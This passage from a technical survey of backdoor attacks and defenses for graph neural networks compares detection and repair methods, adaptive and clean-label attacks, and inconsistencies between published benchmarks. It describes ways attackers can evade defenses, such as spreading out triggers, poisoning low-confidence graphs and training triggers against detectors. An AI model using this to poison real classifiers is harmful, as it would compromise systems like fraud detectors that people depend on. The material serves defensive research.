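PRAETORIAN cut the average ASR from 85.0% to 0.55% across four attacks (SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) on four datasets. The average was 35.1% with GNNGuard, 53.2% with outlier detection and 55.4% with RIGBD. The other two papers that tested RIGBD reported a far lower ASR for it. Yang and colleagues also chose their own benchmark, and they tuned the other defenses on validation data without using information about the triggers.

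The threat model covers only attached subgraphs. A node altered by SPEAR would probably get a low internal-correlation score because its features are hard to infer from its neighbors. Detection would then depend on the external score alone.

### Why deleting suspicious nodes isn't enough

All four of the newer defenses train the final network against the suspects as well as on the remaining nodes. In its simplest form, the loss is

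$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in V_{clean}} \ell\left(f(v), y_v\right) - \lambda \sum_{v \in V_{sus}} \ell\left(f(v), y_t\right)$$

The second sum rewards the network for not assigning suspects to the target class. It has no lower limit, because the penalty ℓ keeps growing as the predicted probability approaches zero. DShield uses the logarithm of the penalty, which grows more slowly, and CoGBD uses a small λ of 0.1.

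Zhang and colleagues found that training against suspected nodes lowered ASR far more than deleting them. With two rounds and only 10% of edges deleted in each, RIGBD found 17.4% of DPGBA's poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. Deleting those nodes and training normally left an ASR of about 80%, while training against them left 1.86%. PRAETORIAN finds over 90% of poisoned nodes on average, but deleting its suspects without the second sum still left an average ASR of 66%.

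One reason is that a few surviving triggers can be enough for an attack to succeed. Another is that some triggers work even when the network was trained on a clean graph. In that setting, DPGBA's triggers succeeded on 34.7% of Cora nodes, compared with the 14.3% expected from random guessing among seven classes.

Training against the trigger can also overcorrect. CoGBD's ASR for DPGBA on PubMed is 0%, although an ordinary network with three classes would misclassify some triggered nodes as the target class. The network has apparently learned to treat a trigger as a sign that a node is not in the target class. An attacker might exploit this by attaching triggers to nodes that do belong to that class. In a fraud detector whose target class is "legitimate", this could cause honest accounts to be flagged as fraudulent. The ASR would not measure these errors because it excludes nodes that belong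 to the target class.

### Attackers who know the defense

DPGBA is in effect an adaptive attack on outlier detection, and it succeeded. The closest thing to an adaptive attack on RIGBD in the main experiments is a DPGBA trigger attached by two edges, which RIGBD still stopped. But an attacker may not need to know about RIGBD to evade it. Yang and colleagues report that reducing UGBA's poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and lowering its similarity threshold raised the ASR under RIGBD from 0.44% to 92.44%.

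Yu and colleagues tried two attacks with extra loss terms aimed at DShield's self-supervised network and at UMAP. They argue that such attacks are difficult because the defender trains these components after the poisoning, so the attacker never has the exact parameters. The dirty-label version had an ASR of only 4.4% on Cora, but clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 76.9% there and from 85.2% to 79.2% on PubMed. Three further attacks used two target classes at once, and the highest ASR among them was 13.4%.

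PRAETORIAN was tested against the widest range of adaptive attacks. The most successful attack at similar clean accuracy used a single trigger node and poisoned only nodes already in the target class, which weakens both scores. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, the defense found 26% of the trigger nodes, and the ASR fell from 53.7% to 18.1%. Poisoning more nodes made the triggers easier to detect.

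Another attack added heavy noise to the trigger features. To exceed 80% ASR on Cora, it needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at least ten points. This trade-off, the dilemma in the paper's title, is much milder on PubMed, where an attacker with 640 poisoned nodes or 50-node triggers could reach the same ASR while lowering clean accuracy by as little as two points on average.

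In a third test, the attacker trained DPGBA against a full copy of PRAETORIAN. The defense cut the ASR from 98.1% to 0%, but clean accuracy on Cora ended at 68.1%. This is about 15 points below a clean model's accuracy, so an attacker who only wanted to damage the model would have succeeded.

Pan and colleagues report no test of CoGBD against an attack designed to evade it. The natural choice for such a test is a feature trigger whose training rewards similarity to the neighbors, as in Xia and colleagues' clean-label attack. CoGBD's near-perfect record against feature triggers comes from tests on SPEAR, which is a poor substitute because its large changes are unusually easy for CoGBD to detect.

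### The cost on an unpoisoned graph

Most graphs a defender checks will presumably be clean, so false alarms matter. CoGBD flags 3% of nodes whether or not there is an attack, but the weighting keeps the loss of accuracy small. On clean graphs, its accuracy was 0.4 points below a GCN's on Cora and Flickr, 0.8 points below on PubMed and 0.3 points above on OGB-arxiv.

RIGBD's rule also always flags at least one node. If there were seven equally sized classes and the labels in its ranking came in random order, it would flag one or two nodes on average. PRAETORIAN first tests whether the scores form two separate groups, and returns a normally trained network if they don't. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that naturally influential nodes, such as hubs, could still cause a false alarm.

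The older architectures can lose more clean accuracy. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GNNGuard was four to six points less accurate than the undefended GCN on clean Cora data, and RobustGCN had a similar drop on OGB-arxiv in three of the four attacks. Computing time also differs widely. PRAETORIAN takes 43 seconds to score the nodes of Cora and 26 minutes for OGB-arxiv, because it blanks out nodes one at a time.

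## How well can backdoored graph classifiers be detected and repaired?

In graph classification, a defender can inspect the training graphs one at a time and discard any of them without changing the rest. Deciding which to discard is hard because, as *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (Jiang and Li, 2022) points out, looking at a graph's structure and features rarely reveals its true label. A person can easily see that a handwritten 3 labeled 7 is wrong, but can't tell at a glance from a molecule's atoms and bonds whether it is toxic. Defenders therefore look at how the model reaches its prediction for each graph.

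### How far does a prediction depend on one subgraph?

An explainer is a method that scores how much each part of a graph contributes to a model's prediction. In a triggered graph, the highest-scoring edges should belong to the trigger. But clean graphs have highest-scoring edges too, so Jiang and Li measure how much the prediction depends on them:

$$\text{Fidelity} = f(G)_y - f(G \setminus S)_y \qquad \text{Infidelity} = f(G)_y - f(S)_y$$

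Here $S$ is the explaining subgraph, $G \setminus S$ is the graph without it, and $f(\cdot)_y$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$, the class it predicts for the whole graph. The explainability score is fidelity minus infidelity, which reduces to $f(S)_y - f(G \setminus S)_y$ because $f(G)_y$ cancels. If a trigger alone gives 0.90 and the rest of the graph gives 0.10, the score is 0.80. In a clean graph whose evidence is spread out, the subgraph might give 0.60 and the rest 0.70, for a score of −0.10.

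The defender calculates this score for a small set of clean graphs and treats any new input that scores higher than all of them as triggered. With 50 typical clean graphs, this rule should flag about one clean input in 51. However, one unusual graph in the set can raise the threshold enough that triggered inputs go undetected.

The defender deletes explaining edges from each suspicious input and classifies the graph again. The number of edges deleted depends on the coefficient of variation of the edge scores, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Jiang and Li reason that a small trigger concentrates importance in a few edges, while a large one spreads it over many, so they delete more edges when the scores are similar. Four edges with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 have a coefficient of 0.61, so the defender would keep about 61% of them. With scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and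 0.4, the coefficient would be 0.24, and the defender would keep about 24%. This rule is risky when the defender flags a clean graph by mistake, because a clean graph whose edges have similar scores would lose most of them.

Jiang and Li tested the method on Bitcoin, AIDS and MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations. On MUTAG, with a trigger size of 20% and 5% of the training graphs poisoned, the ASR fell from 0.77 to 0.05. On AIDS, clean accuracy fell by 0.04 with the same trigger size. Most of the triggered graphs the method missed were sparse. Almost every edge matters in a sparse graph, so strong dependence on a few edges is less suspicious.

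They also found that a small network can learn the trigger later than the ordinary classes. With 4,611 parameters, the attack success rate was still low when clean accuracy peaked, so stopping training at that point nearly disabled the attack. With 27,973 parameters, attack success and clean accuracy rose together. Neither case fits the assumption behind anti-backdoor learning, that a network learns the trigger first.

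### Combining seven measures

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) found in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* that explanatory subgraphs often miss the trigger. GNNExplainer's edge scores picked out all six trigger edges in one MUTAG example, but in an example from DBLP, a set of citation graphs, the scores missed most of the trigger edges. Their detector therefore combines seven measures, six of which come from the explanation process.

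| Measure | What it captures | Expected with a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | Highest class probability for the explaining subgraph alone | Higher |
| Explainability score | A version of Jiang and Li's score | Higher |
| Connectivity | How many edges join the explaining nodes in the original graph | Higher |
| Degree variance | How much the number of neighbors varies across the whole graph | Higher |
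| Subgraph degree variance | The same within the explaining subgraph | Higher |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss falls fastest | Earlier |
| Curvature | How much of the loss has gone by that step | Higher |

The last two measures rely on GNNExplainer improving its explanation step by step. A strong trigger should be easier to find than the scattered evidence behind an ordinary prediction. The pattern reverses for small triggers, so Downer and colleagues compare each measure with its average on clean graphs.

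The defender sets the thresholds using a small set of clean graphs, 50 by default, although 20 gave comparable results against SBA. A measure counts as positive if it falls in the most suspicious quarter of the clean values, and the detector flags a graph with at least k positive measures. If the measures were independent, this rule would flag 87% of clean graphs with k = 1, 56% with k = 2 and 24% with k = 3. Downer and colleagues recommend starting with k = 2.

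In the experiments, 20% of the training graphs were poisoned in six datasets: MUTAG, AIDS, PROTEINS, DBLP and two sets of actors' collaboration networks from IMDB. The attacks included SBA with and without label changes, an attack that overwrites the least important nodes, a motif attack, and TRAP, which uses gradients to choose different edge changes for each graph. GTA could not be tested because of problems with its source code.

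The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned graphs that the detector flags). XGBD is the older defense that tests whether a small explaining subgraph is enough to predict the label. The last column is an estimate from the paper's other figures.

| Attack | Seven measures, k = 2 | Explainability score alone | XGBD | Flagging every graph |
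|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| SBA, clean-label | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Least important nodes | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Motif | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| TRAP | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Adaptive | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

The estimate uses the results for k = 7, where the detector requires all seven measures and so flags almost nothing. Its accuracy should roughly equal the share of clean graphs, which would be 80% if 20% were poisoned. The reported accuracy is 53% for SBA and 13% for the clean-label attack, which suggests that about 47% and 87% of the graphs in these tests, respectively, were poisoned. Flagging every graph gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the poisoned share.

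By this standard, the detector is useful against the adaptive attack, SBA and the attack on unimportant nodes, and somewhat useful against TRAP. Against motifs, it is no better than flagging every graph, and against the clean-label attack it scores lower than that. The paper's best clean-label score, 0.93, comes from loosening the thresholds to the median and requiring only one positive measure. If the measures were independent, these settings would flag 99% of clean graphs.

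The unusually high share of poisoned graphs also makes the detector look more precise than it would be in practice. Its average F1 and accuracy against SBA imply that it flags roughly 78% of poisoned graphs and 18% of clean ones. At those rates, it would catch 39 of the 50 poisoned graphs in a set of 1,000 and raise about 170 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.30. The higher scores in the paper's introduction, such as 0.911 for SBA, are the best results for any single dataset and value of k, and a defender would not know which k to choose.

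Downer and colleagues designed the adaptive attack against their own detector. A generator adds one edge at a time and is trained to choose edges that GNNExplainer scores as unimportant. After each round, the attacker retrains a surrogate on the poisoned data, because the explainer will run on a backdoored model. The detector's average F1 was 0.72 against this attack, compared with 0.79 against SBA. However, the generator is not trained to disguise the elbow or curvature, the two measures that contributed most often when exactly two were positive. Its loss also has no term for attack success, and the ASR was only 61% to 67%. An attacker who also optimized for elbow, curvature and attack success might do considerably better.

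### Why fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

A defender who suspects that a trained model has a backdoor can also try to repair it. The simplest method is fine-tuning, or training the model a little longer on clean graphs. But clean graphs barely activate the parts of the network that respond to the trigger, and the model already classifies most of these graphs correctly, so fine-tuning tends to change those parts very little.

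*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the attack success rate (ASR) on PROTEINS after a GTA attack. The average ASR was 93.9% before repair. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning, in percent.

| Clean data, as a share of the dataset | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.4 | 86.0 | 42.5 |
| 10% | 79.7 | 63.3 | 35.8 |
| 15% | 72.1 | 58.4 | 27.3 |
| 20% | 63.4 | 38.9 | 22.9 |

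Repairing a GCN with 20% of the data, about 220 proteins, still left its ASR above 60%. GIN's lower ASR partly reflects damage to the model. With 5% clean data, its accuracy was 59.7%, about what it would get by assigning every protein to the larger class.

### Repair by distillation

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). GraphNAD, the method from *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model to serve as the teacher and uses the original as the student. The student learns to match the teacher's attention, which is a number for each node in each layer:

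$$\mathcal{A}(v) = \frac{\deg(v)}{\deg_{\max}} \sum_{i} \left|F_i(v)\right|^p$$

$F_i(v)$ is the i-th entry of node v's vector in that layer, deg(v) is the number of neighbors v has, and $\deg_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbors any node in the graph has. The default p is 2, which emphasizes large values. A node with the vector (1, −2) and half the maximum number of neighbors has an attention of 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 2.5, while a node with the vector (3, 0) and the maximum number of neighbors has an attention of 1 × (9 + 0) = 9.

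The training loss has three parts. One compares the two networks' attention after scaling, another compares how their representations change from layer to layer, and the third is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions on clean graphs. The defender needs clean graphs amounting to 3% of the dataset, or 33 proteins in PROTEINS and 60 molecules in AIDS. The results below are percentages for a GIN.

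| Dataset | Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | SBA | 96.3 | 1.5 | 68.4 | 71.3 |
| PROTEINS | GTA | 95.5 | 1.5 | 73.3 | 72.6 |
| PROTEINS | Motif | 42.7 | 1.5 | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| COLLAB | SBA | 77.5 | 0.7 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| COLLAB | GTA | 92.4 | 0.5 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| COLLAB | Motif | 81.5 | 0.5 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| AIDS | SBA | 80.9 | 0.6 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
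| AIDS | GTA | 100 | 0.6 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| AIDS | Motif | 77.5 | 0.6 | 98.2 | 98.9 |
| Fingerprints | SBA | 91.7 | 0.8 | 61.6 | 59.8 |
| Fingerprints | GTA | 99.1 | 3.5 | 60.3 | 59.0 |
| Fingerprints | Motif | 100 | 1.0 | 61.1 | 59.4 |

GraphNAD clearly does better than fine-tuning, and accuracy falls by at most 5.7 points. Anti-backdoor learning also reduced GTA's attack success rate (ASR) to 5.0% on PROTEINS, but accuracy fell to 61.1%. GraphNAD kept the ASR below 10% on all four datasets even with clean data equal to 1% of the dataset.

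However, the PROTEINS results look too good. PROTEINS has only two classes, so an ASR of 1.5% means the model classified almost every triggered protein correctly, even though it misclassified more than a quarter of clean ones. Either most of its errors on clean proteins are in the target class, or the trigger now makes it less likely to predict that class. The paper reports that accuracy on the target class drops somewhat.

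It is also unclear why the method works so well. The teacher begins as a copy of the backdoored model, and the fine-tuning results suggest that its own backdoor largely survives. Zhang and colleagues argue that attention amplifies the small differences between teacher and student, which exposes the neurons responsible for the backdoor. Their ablation, apparently on the AIDS dataset, shows that comparing attention and comparing layer changes both matter. The ASR was 38.7% with neither comparison, 3.6% with only attention, 10.3% with only layer changes, and 0.6% with both.

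A defender without any of the original data can use a related public dataset, but the repaired model loses more accuracy. Repairing AIDS models with molecules from two other collections, NCI1 and NCI109, left an ASR between 0% and 18%. Accuracy fell to between 81% and 96%, and 81% is barely better than assigning every molecule to the larger class.

The team also tested an adaptive version of GTA that trains its triggers to keep the backdoored model's attention close to a clean model's. GraphNAD reduced the attack's ASR from at least 91% to between 0% and 7.9%. Accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, though the paper describes the loss as minimal. An attacker can therefore make the repair reduce accuracy substantially, even if the backdoor doesn't survive.

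### What if the labels are correct?

Clean-label attacks weaken explanation-based screening of the training data. The poisoned molecules truly belong to the target class, so other features support their labels, and removing the trigger may barely change the prediction. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to a graph from another class, and the prediction should depend heavily on it. Because Jiang and Li's method checks incoming graphs, it may suit clean-label attacks better than Downer and colleagues' training-set screening, but Jiang and Li report no clean-label test.

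Anomaly detectors are also less effective when the trigger resembles ordinary structure. On AIDS, SIGNET's AUC was 99.3% against GTA but 72.7% against DPSBA, the clean-label attack that trains its triggers against discriminators. Wang and colleagues used SIGNET to discard the most anomalous 5% of the AIDS training graphs. This weakened the older attacks considerably but hardly affected DPSBA.

The AUC suggests that DPSBA survives filtering because the filter misses most of its poisoned graphs. This is simpler than the paper's explanation, which is that a few poisoned graphs are enough even when the filter finds most of them. If anomaly scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 72.7% would place only about a fifth of the poisoned graphs in the top 5% of scores. For GTA, the same calculation gives more than four-fifths.

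A low AUC does not show that a trigger is undetectable. Wang and colleagues present a theorem that any detector's AUC is at least (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between clean and triggered graphs (0 if the two distributions are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). The bound holds only for the best possible detector. If it held for every detector, an AUC below 50% would be impossible, but their own results include one of 31.5%. On the AIDS dataset, the detector OCGIN reached an AUC of 86.5% against the DPSBA attack. An AUC that high requires a TV of at least 0.48, so the triggers are still far from indistinguishable.

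*Boosting Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* strengthens clean-label attacks without disguising the trigger. The first method it tests comes from video classification and makes the true class harder to recognize before the trigger is added. On NCI1, doing this by flipping edges lowered the ASR because the network learned the flipped edges as part of the trigger. The ASR recovered when the attacker also flipped edges in the test graphs.

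The paper's own attack instead combines two ideas described earlier. It places the trigger nodes far apart and poisons the target-class graphs that a surrogate model classifies with the least confidence. It starts the trigger at a node with few neighbors and repeatedly adds the node whose distance to the nearest chosen node is greatest. In a chain of nine nodes, a three-node trigger would occupy the two ends and the middle. With 10% of the training graphs poisoned, placement and selection together raised the ASR by 20 to 38 points for a GCN and 12 to 28 points for a GIN across four datasets.

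When the attacker could change labels, the best choice was instead to poison graphs from other classes that the surrogate classified with high confidence. Combined with the same placement, this raised the ASR on NCI1 from 66.3% to 86.7% for a GCN and from 71.5% to 91.2% for a GIN.

The only defense in the study is randomized subsampling, which reduced the improved attack's ASR on a GIN by just 1.5 to 3.5 points. This version of the defense is very weak, so the result is poor support for the paper's conclusion that the attack resists certified defenses. Each subsample keeps 80% of node pairs, compared with 10% by default in the original defense, so it retains on average eight of the ten pairs in a five-node trigger. Even a single changed pair appears in 80% of the subsamples, so the certificate cannot cover any trigger.

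The study does not test an anomaly detector or an explanation-based defense. Either might work, because the trigger's edges, about eight in all, connect distant parts of a molecule, creating shortcuts that ordinary molecules would rarely have. Poisoning low-confidence graphs could also make predictions depend more on the trigger, which would raise the explainability score.

Other recent attacks may be even harder for these defenses to detect. *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning* (Wang et al., 2025) uses data augmentations, such as masking node features, as triggers. Deleting edges cannot remove a feature-masking trigger. Sun and Dai (2025) combine clean labels with a semantic trigger, which occurs naturally in the data and so need not involve a rare subgraph.

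GraphNAD does not inspect labels or search for unusual subgraphs, so in principle it could repair models after clean-label attacks. But all three attacks in its main tests change labels, and its adaptive attack is a version of GTA. DPSBA's evaluation includes anomaly detection and subsampling but no explanation-based detection or distillation. DShield's evaluation comes closest to testing a graph-specific defense against a clean-label attack. It included a graph version of GCBA, which keeps labels correct in node classification. No published experiment appears to have tested GraphNAD, DShield or the seven-measure detector against DPSBA or the strengthened clean-label attack.

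## Why do published results disagree, and what should a benchmark hold fixed?

Published results conflict on whether RIGBD, a defense based on random edge deletion, stops GTA on OGB-arxiv. Ding and colleagues measured an ASR of 53.56% under the defense, while Pan and colleagues measured 0%. RIGBD's developers also found ASRs close to 0%.

The results for outlier detection differ just as much. The table gives the ASR in percent.

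| Tested by | GTA, Cora | GTA, PubMed | UGBA, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dai | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ding and colleagues | 44.0 | 85.4 | 20.8 |
| Pan and colleagues | 59.6 | 40.0 | 23.5 |

The zeros may come from the way Zhang and Dai score removed triggers. The gap between 85.4% and 40.0% is harder to explain. Both teams used three-node triggers against a GCN and poisoned almost the same number of nodes, so the remaining possible causes are differences in the filter's cutoff, the tuning of the attack and the code.

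### Different budgets under the same name

The number of poisoned nodes varies widely between papers, and sometimes within a single paper. The counts for Ding and colleagues are calculated from their percentages of the training graph.

| Tested by | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| Ding and colleagues, no defense or pruning | 11 | 79 | 677 |
| Ding and colleagues, outlier detection or RIGBD | 22 | 158 | 1,355 |
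| Pan and colleagues | 40 | 160 | 565 |

On Cora, 40 poisoned nodes are roughly one for every five clean labeled training nodes, and ten are about one for every twenty. Ding and colleagues doubled the budget for some defenses, so their undefended GTA result (75.0%) and their RIGBD result (53.6%) come from attacks with different budgets, and the difference between them does not measure the effect of the defense.

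The larger budget probably does not explain why RIGBD failed to stop GTA, though. At the same 1% rate, RIGBD reduced the attack success rates of UGBA, DPGBA and both random-trigger attacks to 0% on OGB-arxiv. RIGBD may instead have picked the wrong target class in some of the GTA runs and failed completely in those. Attack success rates of about 67% in four runs and 0% in the fifth would give the reported average. The results of the five individual runs would show whether this happened.

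Results can also conflict within one paper. Dai and colleagues report two ASRs for SBA-Samp with 2,400 poisoned nodes, 75.5% and 61.0%. Different random draws could explain the gap, since results with random triggers vary a lot from run to run. Against a GAT on OGB-arxiv, SBA-Gen's ASR averaged 25.8% with a standard deviation of 20.3 points.

Another discrepancy cannot be due to chance. In their main results, Dai and colleagues report average ASRs on PubMed of 86.6% for GTA and 92.3% for UGBA, but their separate results for the three architectures average 92.2% and 97.4%. The undefended averages for the other datasets match, so the PubMed averages are probably about five points too low.

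### What an average hides

Averaging over architectures can change which attack appears better. The table gives the ASR, in percent, that Dai and colleagues measured without a defense.

| Victim | GTA, Cora | UGBA, Cora | GTA, Flickr | UGBA, Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 96.9 |
| GraphSAGE | 99.5 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| GAT | 72.3 | 99.3 | 66.2 | 96.5 |
| Average | 90.3 | 97.0 | 88.6 | 97.4 |

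UGBA has the higher average on both datasets, but its lead comes entirely from the GAT. A study that used only a GCN or GraphSAGE would have found GTA equal or better.

The GAT results are also the least certain. GTA's standard deviation on Cora was 27.7 points over five runs, so the standard error of its average is 27.7/√5, or about 12 points. Reducing that to three points would take about 85 runs. On OGB-arxiv, Ding and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.7% for GTA against a GAT, while the other two teams measured more than 90%. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, a random trigger reached 94.9% against the same architecture, so the network could clearly learn a backdoor.

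Papers can also agree without independently confirming each other. Pan and colleagues report the same ASR and clean accuracy as Ding and colleagues, to two decimals, for the GTA, UGBA and SPEAR attacks against RobustGCN on OGB-arxiv. For GTA, both report 86.86% ASR and 61.01% clean accuracy. Separate experiments would almost never match this closely, so Pan and colleagues probably reused the earlier figures, in which case their paper does not replicate those results.

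### Who gets tuned?

Researchers often tune a new method more than the methods they compare it with. Ding and colleagues adjusted SPEAR's settings for each defense. Pan and colleagues searched nine values for each of two weights in CoGBD, ten values for a third setting and eleven for a fourth, which allows 8,910 combinations. Their plots show how the ASR changes with some of these settings, but a real defender has no triggered test nodes and so cannot measure the ASR. A fair comparison would tune every defense using only the poisoned graph and clean validation labels, with the same number of trials.

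### How a budget reverses a ranking

In the budget experiment by Pan and colleagues on OGB-arxiv, SPEAR is the strongest attack with 113 poisoned nodes, with an ASR of 96.3% compared to 95.4% for GTA and 93.4% for UGBA. With 565 poisoned nodes, GTA leads with almost 100%, followed by UGBA at 97.6% and SPEAR at 96.8%. The larger budget adds 4.5 points for GTA and 4.1 for UGBA but only 0.5 for SPEAR, so two teams that each tested a different one of these budgets would disagree about which attack is strongest.

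Unmatched budgets can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SPEAR beats UGBA by 2.9 points when both poison 113 nodes, but UGBA beats SPEAR by 1.3 points when UGBA poisons 565 nodes and SPEAR poisons 113.

Even the ranking at 565 nodes is uncertain. GTA ranks first of the four attacks there, but its 92.7% in the main comparison, which used the same budget and trigger size, would put it last.

### A benchmark for federated backdoors

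Bkd-FedGNN (Liu et al.) compares backdoors systematically, but only in federated learning. Seven of its 13 datasets are for node classification: three citation networks, two coauthor networks and two networks of products bought together. The other six are for graph classification and contain molecules, proteins and synthetic graphs.

The main comparison combines five trigger types, three trigger positions and three architectures on every dataset, for 315 node configurations and 270 graph configurations. Another 1,140 configurations test individual factors, such as trigger size or the number of malicious clients, with the rest at their defaults. Liu and colleagues ran each of the 1,725 configurations five times. They count 13 factors but list eight, seven of which apply to both tasks. Varying one factor at a time keeps the experiment manageable, but it cannot show whether, for example, a larger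 budget helps random triggers more than learned ones.

For node classification, placing triggers by importance gave a much higher ASR than random placement. The two importance measures were a node's number of neighbors and how tightly its neighborhood is clustered. For graph classification, placement by importance gave a higher ASR against a GCN, but random placement did better against GAT and GraphSAGE. Adaptive triggers had a higher ASR than universal triggers on most models in node classification, but a lower ASR in graph classification.

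The paper's list of takeaways omits these distinctions. According to the list, attacks generally succeed more often with adaptive triggers, triggers at important positions, larger poisoning rates, more malicious clients, and data that differ between clients. The detailed results contradict each of these five claims for at least one task or architecture.

Some findings also conflict with work outside federated learning. In one graph-classification comparison, a universal trigger with short paths between its nodes reached 82.2% when placed in clustered positions, while randomly placed GTA triggers reached 13.9%. Zhang and colleagues had found in 2021 that such short-path triggers were weaker than ordinary random ones, and GTA beat universal triggers in every graph task of its original paper. In that paper, though, the attacker controlled the model's weights rather than one client's training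 data. The comparison also changed both trigger type and position, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

Liu and colleagues tested only general federated defenses, such as taking the median of the clients' updates, so their benchmark cannot settle disputes about RIGBD or outlier detection. The defenses they tested had limited effect.

### What benchmarks of other graph attacks show

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that plant no trigger and mainly change a few edges near a chosen node to make the model misclassify it. They note that the older Graph Robustness Benchmark concentrates on evasion attacks against the graph as a whole and omits poisoning and attacks on chosen nodes. Their study took 453,461 training runs, used five data splits with three runs on each, and tuned every victim and surrogate model on validation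 data.

This selection changed the results considerably. When an attack called SGA was used for poisoning, tuning the GIN victim model changed its misclassification rate by an average of 15.27%. Tuned victims were generally more vulnerable on Cora and CiteSeer but sometimes more robust on PubMed, so there is no simple way to correct the results of studies that used untuned models.

The choice of nodes to attack also mattered. Many earlier studies by convention attacked 40 nodes: the ten that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence, the ten it classifies correctly with the least, and twenty random ones. Ngo and colleagues added groups with the most and the fewest neighbors. Attacks on the best-connected nodes, or hubs, succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even without a defense. Backdoor studies usually test a random tenth of all nodes, which avoids the bias of a hand-picked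 sample. But most nodes in a citation network have few neighbors, so the average is still a poor measure of how well attacks work on hubs. If the model gives equal weight to each neighbor's vector, a trigger node attached to a hub with a hundred neighbors supplies less than a hundredth of the hub's new vector.

Rankings changed most between types of graph. The table gives the percentage of attacked nodes that a GCN misclassified after the attacker changed one edge at test time. Connected nodes usually share a class in Cora but not in Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages.

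| Attack | Cora | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 1.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 62.4 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 69.9 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 24.9 |

Nettack slightly outperforms FGA on Cora but has almost no effect on Squirrel. Homophily may not be the only cause, because the graphs also differ in density. Squirrel has about 42 edges per node, while Cora has fewer than two. Studies of backdoors in node classification usually use Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, none of which is like Squirrel.

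L¹D-RND is a deliberately simple attack that picks edges using only node degrees and features, so a more complex attack is hard to justify unless it does better. On homophilous graphs, L¹D-RND did poorly against undefended models but had the highest success rate in 37 of 90 settings where the victim model had a defense.

GNNGuard was the best defense on the homophilous graphs, holding the average misclassification rate to about 5% when one edge was changed at test time. In tests by Pan and colleagues, however, it had no effect on DPGBA's backdoor on OGB-arxiv. Robustness to ordinary attacks is therefore a poor guide to robustness against backdoors. On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and its misclassification rate was zero under all attacks. Attacks on edges cannot affect a model that no longer uses them, but the model also loses any information the edges carried.

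Software libraries can remove some accidental differences between experiments. *Framework GNN-AID* (Lukyanov, Drobyshevskiy and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library with seven attacks, seven defenses and eight explanation methods. The library records versions of models and results so that others can repeat an analysis. Two older libraries, DeepRobust and GreatX, offer more attacks and defenses but no explanation methods. GNN-AID lets users choose attacks on training data and test inputs independently, but a backdoor experiment must link the two because the same trigger generator must supply both. Users must still choose the budget, the victim and how to score success, and the backdoor papers differ in these choices.

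### A protocol for backdoors

A benchmark should release the data splits, the poisoned graphs and the triggered test inputs along with the code, so that every defense faces the same attack. For instance, running RIGBD on the two GTA-poisoned versions of OGB-arxiv would show whether the conflict comes from the attack or from the defense. The benchmark also has to fix how it scores inputs that a defense rejects. Counting a rejected input as a failed attack is reasonable only if rejected clean inputs count as errors too.

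The poisoning budget is better measured as a share of the labeled nodes than of the whole graph, because the victim trains on labels. Budgets of 1%, 5% and 20% would poison about 2, 11 and 43 nodes on Cora and 135, 677 and 2,710 on OGB-arxiv. These budgets cover most of the range in the papers above. A budget of zero, with triggers only in the test inputs, gives the baseline ASR.

Even when the number of poisoned nodes matches, a subgraph trigger and a feature trigger are not equivalent, because there is no natural way to equate three new nodes with 29 altered features. A benchmark could adjust each trigger until a reference detector separates triggered from clean nodes equally well for every attack, and then compare the ASRs. It would need several detectors, since each misses some triggers. It should also limit the size of each feature change, which SPEAR leaves open.

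In graph classification, the benchmark should fix the number of trigger nodes in one experiment and their share of the graph in another. A trigger that covers 20% of the graph has about three nodes in an average AIDS molecule and 121 in an average Windows program. For attacks that overwrite part of the graph, a useful control is to overwrite the same nodes with a pattern that never appeared in training. This measures how much of the attack success rate comes from destroying evidence for the true class.

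A benchmark should tune the victim model's settings on the poisoned graph, since a real victim has no other data. Ngo and colleagues tuned on clean data, which suits evasion attacks better. The benchmark should also report results for GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE separately and list every run, because an average can make a defense that fails completely in one run out of five look like one that always works moderately well. Four attacks, eight defenses, four datasets, three architectures and four budgets, with 15 runs of each combination, would require 23,040 training runs, about a twentieth as many as Ngo and colleagues used.

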